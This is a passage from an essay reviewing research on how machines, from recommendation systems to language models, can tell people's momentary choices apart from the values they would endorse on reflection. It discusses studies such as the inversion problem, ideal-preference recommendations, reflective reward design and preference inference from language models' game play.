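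The middle columns of the table show that participants still made mistakes. They were right that other players cared more about themselves than about a stranger, but they underestimated the difference. They also expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, but the choices suggested the opposite. Players who watched enough rounds could correct these mistakes, because the preferences in this experiment guide action. The experiment did not show whether selfish players approved of being selfish.

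### Testing predictions about reflection

None of these studies observed anyone's idealized values, and no study could, but researchers could test the first few steps toward them. For example, they could ask Tomas's friends what he will think of the raids once he knows how his brother died. They could then tell him how his brother died and ask what he thinks of the raids on several calm days over the following months. His answers would still be self-reports, but repeated answers given in private would be harder to dismiss as a passing mood or an attempt to please the questioner.

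Such a study should include friends who approve of the raids and friends who don't. If both groups predicted his later views equally well, that would suggest they were drawing on what they knew about him. If each group did well only when he ended up agreeing with it, they would have been relying on their own values, and they would be bad at predicting the views of anyone who disagreed with them.

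## What this means for an AI that learns preferences with human-like assumptions

Tomas's friends can check how well they know him by asking him again on a calm day. A recommendation system usually has only a record of what people clicked, bought or watched, and its designers have to decide which of those actions show what people want.

Armstrong proposes that a machine should make this decision as a human observer would. The machine could predict people without human assumptions, and according to *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, it would be simpler for it to assume that everyone is fully rational. A reply to the post concludes that an AI needs human empathy to separate people's preferences from their mistakes as people do.

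### Two pantries with the same predictions

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more food. The owner can't resist Doritos and has learned to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry orders large bags, and then more of them, because the owner eats every bag. The owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to and would barely pay to keep the pantry. This doesn't help the manufacturer either, since Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that it only wants customers who stay happy with the product.

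Suppose two automated pantries both predict a 95 percent chance that an open bag will be empty by midnight. One treats the eating as a preference and orders more, while the other treats it as a lapse and goes back to ordering small bags. Because their forecasts are equally good, the owner's eating can't show which pantry has correctly identified what the owner would endorse.

Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem. The designers care about a mental state that the data don't record, so they have to infer it from behavior using a theory of how mental states produce behavior. The researchers compare this to sonar. A submarine's crew knows only how long an echo takes to return. To turn that time into a distance, they also need to know how fast sound travels through water of that temperature, pressure and salinity, which they can't learn by recording more echoes. If the speed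 is 1,500 meters per second, an echo that returns after two seconds means an object 1,500 meters away.

The comparison makes psychology look a little better than it is. Physicists can measure the speed of sound by timing an echo over a known distance, but nobody can calibrate a theory of psychology against a person whose values are already known. Kleinberg and colleagues hope to recover what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. This is a more modest goal than recovering people's true preferences, which they don't expect anyone ever to measure. It is close to identifying what people would endorse after ordinary reflection, and doesn't extend to idealized values.

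Their best real example is an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. Facebook's news feed ranked posts by how likely the user was to engage with them. In the United States, it placed posts by friends of another race lower, and in India it did the same to posts by Muslim friends of Hindu users. This held after the researchers controlled for how much the content interested the user. When the researchers asked users which posts they wanted to see, they valued both groups of friends about equally.

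Even if users just gave the researchers the respectable answer, evidence from what people did supports treating some of the hurried clicks as lapses. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where people choose more carefully, did not show the same pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that designers compare quick actions, such as clicking, with slower ones, such as reading an article to the end. If the two suggest different preferences, the clicks deserve less trust. Small surveys could then help interpret much larger datasets. If a sample shows that 50-year-olds regret their Doritos and 18-year-old athletes don't, the pantry can treat similar customers accordingly. But even the slowest actions in the data may be somewhat biased, so designers still need a theory of what fully deliberate choices would look like.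 They also have to assume that a deliberate answer should override a click, which is a sensible normative assumption but not one that clicks can establish.

### Recommending what people ideally want

Designers can at least test whether people are happier with a system that makes this assumption. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 6,488 people that compared content recommendations based on a person's actual preferences with ones based on their ideal preferences. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off, were more likely to think they had spent their time well, and were willing to pay more.

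A company that judged the two systems by clicks would therefore have chosen the one that users found less worthwhile. The result is good evidence that the difference between wanting and approving matters in practice, and that a machine can respond to it. It is weaker evidence that the machine identified the values people endorse. Someone may say that reading serious news was time well spent because they think they ought to read it, whether or not they would still think so a month later. Willingness to pay is a somewhat more independent check.

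*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) suggests other ways to move algorithms from people's "wants" toward their "shoulds". One is to observe behavior for longer, which could reveal that someone keeps buying snacks and then throwing them out. Another is to train the system on people who make better decisions or are in a desirable state, such as safer drivers or happier users. The second method is riskier because whoever picks these people also decides what counts as better, and other users might not want the same things.

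### When the intended values predict worse

Researchers can't tell a person what to value and then test whether a machine recovers it, but they can come close with language models. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three models written instructions about what to care about and then inferred their preferences from how they played games. They scored each outcome by

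U = (1/10) × {m × [(1 − a) × X + a × Y] − q × |X − Y| + e × E}.

X is the model's own money, Y is its partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The model gives weights m, q and e to money, inequality and the environment, and a is the share of m that goes to the partner's money. A negative q means the model favors inequality. The absolute values of m, q and e must add up to one.

The researchers also allowed for five ways a player might fail to act on these preferences. It might choose inconsistently, discount the future, look only one step ahead, tend to repeat (or avoid repeating) its last move, or sometimes choose at random. They estimated these tendencies together with the preferences.

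Each model played with 24 sets of instructions, 23 of which specified a definite balance of priorities. In one game, players could contribute to a shared good at a cost to themselves. In another, they had to contribute enough to reduce the risk of a shared loss. In the third, they drew on a resource that could run out. Each game lasted one to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule the model knew. For each game, Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios, running 100 of them ten times each, for a planned 1,400 plays by each model under each set of instructions.

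The inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games, but they were sometimes far off. For models told to care only about the environment, the average inferred environmental weight was 0.985 in the game about shared risk, 0.879 in the game about a shared good, and 0.423 in the game about a shared resource.

Abels and colleagues then fitted two versions of their model to three-quarters of the scenarios and used them to predict choices in the rest. One version kept the preferences at their intended values and estimated only the five tendencies. The other estimated both, and it predicted better in every game on all six measures, which included how often it predicted the exact choice and how much probability it gave to what the player did. Designers who chose between the two only by predictive accuracy would therefore reject the preferences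 that the researchers had asked the models to have.

The departures were probably more than noise, because some recurred across games. A model fitted to one game also usually predicted exact choices in another at least as well as assuming that the player acted optimally on its instructions. Still, an instruction isn't an endorsed value, and the language models may have misunderstood their instructions. These described priorities in words, so a language model might not have distinguished a weight of one-third from one-half. The experiment shows that the preferences that best predict behavior can differ from the ones somebody intended, even when the model used to infer them could have attributed the difference to imperfect decision-making. It doesn't show how often this happens with people and the values they endorse.

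Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. A player that contributes little may not care about its partner, or it may not be thinking far enough ahead. Similarly, a utility difference of 0.2 between two options, multiplied by a precision of 10, produces the same 88 percent chance of choosing the better one as a difference of 0.5 multiplied by a precision of 4. Some of the separation comes from assumptions. The model requires the weights to add up to one, which helps separate utility from precision. Like most inverse-planning models, it also assumes that no player reliably picks what it values least. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they would need a separate defense if a machine used them to decide what people want.

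### Why trust the human prior?

An engineer could defend a human prior by appealing to evolution, tests of accuracy, agreement among people, or the consent of the person whose values the machine infers. Each defense supports some kinds of attribution better than others.

| Defense of the human prior | Action-guiding preferences | Endorsed values | Idealized values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution made it reliable | Good support in situations like those our ancestors faced | Some support for lasting commitments, less where people act against what they approve of | Little support beyond the first few corrections |
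| Tests show that it is reliable | Strong support where it predicts new choices | Support where people give stable answers after reflection | Support for corrections that people can actually undergo |
| Observers agree | Weak support without a check on behavior | Some support if observers with opposing moral views agree | Weak support, since observers may share a bias |
| The person consents | Permission to use the attribution | Permission, and some evidence if the person can correct it | Permission to use a particular procedure |

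Evolution gives less reason to trust these assumptions in a machine than in a human observer, even for ordinary preferences. Our ancestors learned to interpret people who shared meat and quarreled over raids. They never encountered a system that could test a thousand snacks on someone and keep offering the one that was hardest to resist. Human accuracy may also depend on the observer being human. Tomas's aunt can imagine herself in his place because she resembles him. If a machine copied only her assumption that other people are like oneself, it would treat people as if they were machines. It would also need a model of a human self, and the engineer would have to choose which human to model.

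Direct tests are a better defense because they can reveal accuracy that evolution did not produce. Friends and medical surrogates have some success in such tests, but they combine the prior with years of evidence about the person, so their results don't show that the prior would work for a machine with a week of someone's browsing history. The engineer would have to test the machine itself on the kind of question it will answer and the kind of person it will serve.

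Such tests could also show that human-like assumptions are unnecessary. In the Swiss survey, always guessing the majority's answer would have matched more treatment preferences than people's partners did. If a statistical method beats human judgment at predicting what patients say after careful thought, an engineer has good reason to use it for that purpose, even if its assumptions are strange. But researchers must decide which answers count as correct before they can test a method, and there are no answers to collect for a fully idealized value.

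Agreement among observers is useful only if they make different mistakes. Suppose nine observers are each right 68 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question. The majority will be right about 87 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but still only 68 percent if they all make the same errors. Observers' moral opinions influence what they think others value deep down, so a hundred people with the same politics may tell us little more than one of them would. It would be stronger evidence if Tomas's warlike cousins and his peaceful aunt both said that he was sick of raiding.

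Armstrong thinks normative assumptions are part of what defines a person's reward function, so he could reply that agreement between people helps define preferences. Shared human judgment might then be a sensible way to decide what "preference" means for an AI. This would work for most people most of the time, but it could also build in the majority's misreadings of people who differ from them, such as autistic people.

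Consent can make it acceptable to act on an attribution without making the attribution accurate. Consent is most helpful when it settles which of a person's reactions should count. The pantry's owner could say that the shopping list they write on Sunday morning should override whatever they eat on Friday night. They would then have specified which of their desires they want the machine to serve, just as Ben does when he asks Ada to keep the wine away from him.

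General consent to "human-like assumptions" would give the machine much less information, because few people could foresee what those assumptions would imply about them. Approval of a finished summary isn't very reliable either, since participants in Hall and colleagues' experiment failed to notice about half of the reversed opinions. An owner can also choose a procedure for idealizing their preferences, perhaps by letting the pantry correct their beliefs about nutrition but not change their tastes. The owner's choice would give the result some authority, but another procedure might have given a different result.

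### Inferring values from other values

A machine might rely less on behavior if it understood how a person's values fit together. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) starts from the fact that people value many things they have never had a chance to show they care about. For instance, de Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. A scorpion would threaten the cousin's health, which the cousin almost certainly values.

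The same reasoning can work in both directions. If Miriam doesn't want the flu and believes that a vaccine will help, a machine can infer that she values being vaccinated. If it sees her get the vaccine, it can infer that she values avoiding the flu. A utility function that only ranks outcomes would lose this connection because it can't represent that she values one thing for the sake of another.

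On this account, the value of an outcome o is its value for its own sake, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every other outcome x that o affects.

Impact(o, x) is the expected value, as far as x is concerned, if o happens, minus the expected value if it doesn't. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 30 percent to 10 percent. The impact is then (−10 × 0.1) − (−10 × 0.3), or 2. If a sore arm is worth −0.5, she values being vaccinated at 1.5.

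Besides filling in missing preferences, this method could let a machine estimate how a preference would change after one factual correction, without observing the change. Suppose a smoker gets 3 units of pleasure from smoking, values a serious illness at −100 and believes that smoking raises the risk of it by 1 percentage point. Smoking is then worth 2 units to the smoker. If the true increase is 15 points, the same basic values imply that smoking is worth −12. The machine could make the same kind of estimate for Tomas's desire to avenge his brother.

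The proposal narrows the gap between what people do and what they would endorse with better information, but it does not close it, because the machine needs the basic values before it can calculate the rest. If it mistakes the pantry owner's craving for something they value for its own sake, it may conclude that they should have more Doritos. The calculation also will not decide between loyalty and mercy if Tomas values both for their own sake. The paper ends with the question of whether an AI should help a misinformed smoker to smoke. Knowing exactly what the smoker wants now, and what they would want with accurate beliefs, would not settle that question.

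### Asking people to reflect

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) propose that a machine should help people reflect instead of guessing what they would conclude. Their system shows a person several examples of an AI agent's behavior and asks for comments. A language model then suggests which features the person seems to be relying on and which others they might consider. The person can accept or reject these suggestions and revise earlier comments. Once the person confirms that their view is stable, the system asks about the examples it finds hardest to judge.

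In the first of two studies, 21 participants decided whether an agent gathering apples among other agents' orchards was behaving respectfully. The reflective system predicted their judgments with an average balanced accuracy (which gives equal weight to each kind of answer) of 68 percent. A similar system without the reflective conversation reached 59 percent. In the second study, nine participants judged what a self-driving car should do when someone would be harmed either way. Average accuracy was 65 percent with reflection and 53 percent without it.

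Other methods sometimes did better than reflection. In the study of self-driving cars, an ordinary neural network reached 79 percent accuracy, though it was trained on 30 of a participant's own judgments and the reflective system used only six examples. In the study of respect, networks trained on 30 examples per person averaged 59 percent, and a single network trained on everyone's judgments did no better than chance. Participants disagreed a good deal about what respect meant, so a system that learned one definition from all of them would have served many of them badly.

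This approach narrows the gap to endorsed values more directly than de Font-Reaulx's, because people do some of the reflecting themselves. But the conversation may change the values it is supposed to uncover. Blair and colleagues report that the system's suggestions shaped how participants defined respect, and they name five who reconsidered their definitions after seeing alternatives. Participants judged the test examples after this conversation, so the system's accuracy partly reflects how well it predicted opinions it had just helped to form.

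Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that this problem is unavoidable because asking about preferences always helps shape them. They cite the finding that people favor a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the probabilities are the same. They therefore want designers to govern how AI systems influence preferences over time. Among other things, they say people should endorse the changes on reflection, and limits should protect people from manipulation.

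This is a sensible response to the risk of mindshaping, which could be much greater when one system talks to millions of people. But a system that can change someone's preferences may also be able to make them approve of the change, as in Carlsmith's example of brainwashing. Researchers could measure some of this influence by giving randomly chosen groups different suggestions and asking for their views again several weeks later. If people's definitions of respect still depended on the suggestions they received, the system would be shaping their values as well as finding them. That might sometimes be acceptable, since friends also influence one another's values, but designers shouldn't mistake it for accurate mind reading.

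### Redefining human values

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes avoiding the problem by giving the AI a different target: human values defined through evolutionary psychology, using the moral intuitions that people share because they evolved in similar ways. This is an alternative to Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which aims at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. According to the post, nobody knows whether that process would lead to a single result.

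Scientists could then study human values as they study other evolved traits. The post also expresses hope for a "theory of errors" that would explain when intuitions go wrong, especially in situations very different from those in which they evolved. However, the post says that shared intuitions can rank only some outcomes. They clearly count against killing everyone and in favor of fairness, but they are compatible with many different utility functions.

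This changes where the gap lies but doesn't narrow it. An AI could learn everything about humans' shared moral intuitions and still not know whether Tomas approves of his own part in the raids. The post's idea of error also differs from his. It calls giving moral weight to AI systems a maladaptive mistake, though it accepts that the impulse to do so is natural. By the same reasoning, a couple who decide not to have children might be making a mistake, even if they have thought about it for years and are happy with their choice.

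An AI can reasonably learn the shared intuitions first and individual preferences later, because the shared intuitions help it avoid catastrophes that nearly everyone opposes. But an assistant that serves particular people will often have to choose between values they share, such as freedom and safety, which those people may weigh differently.
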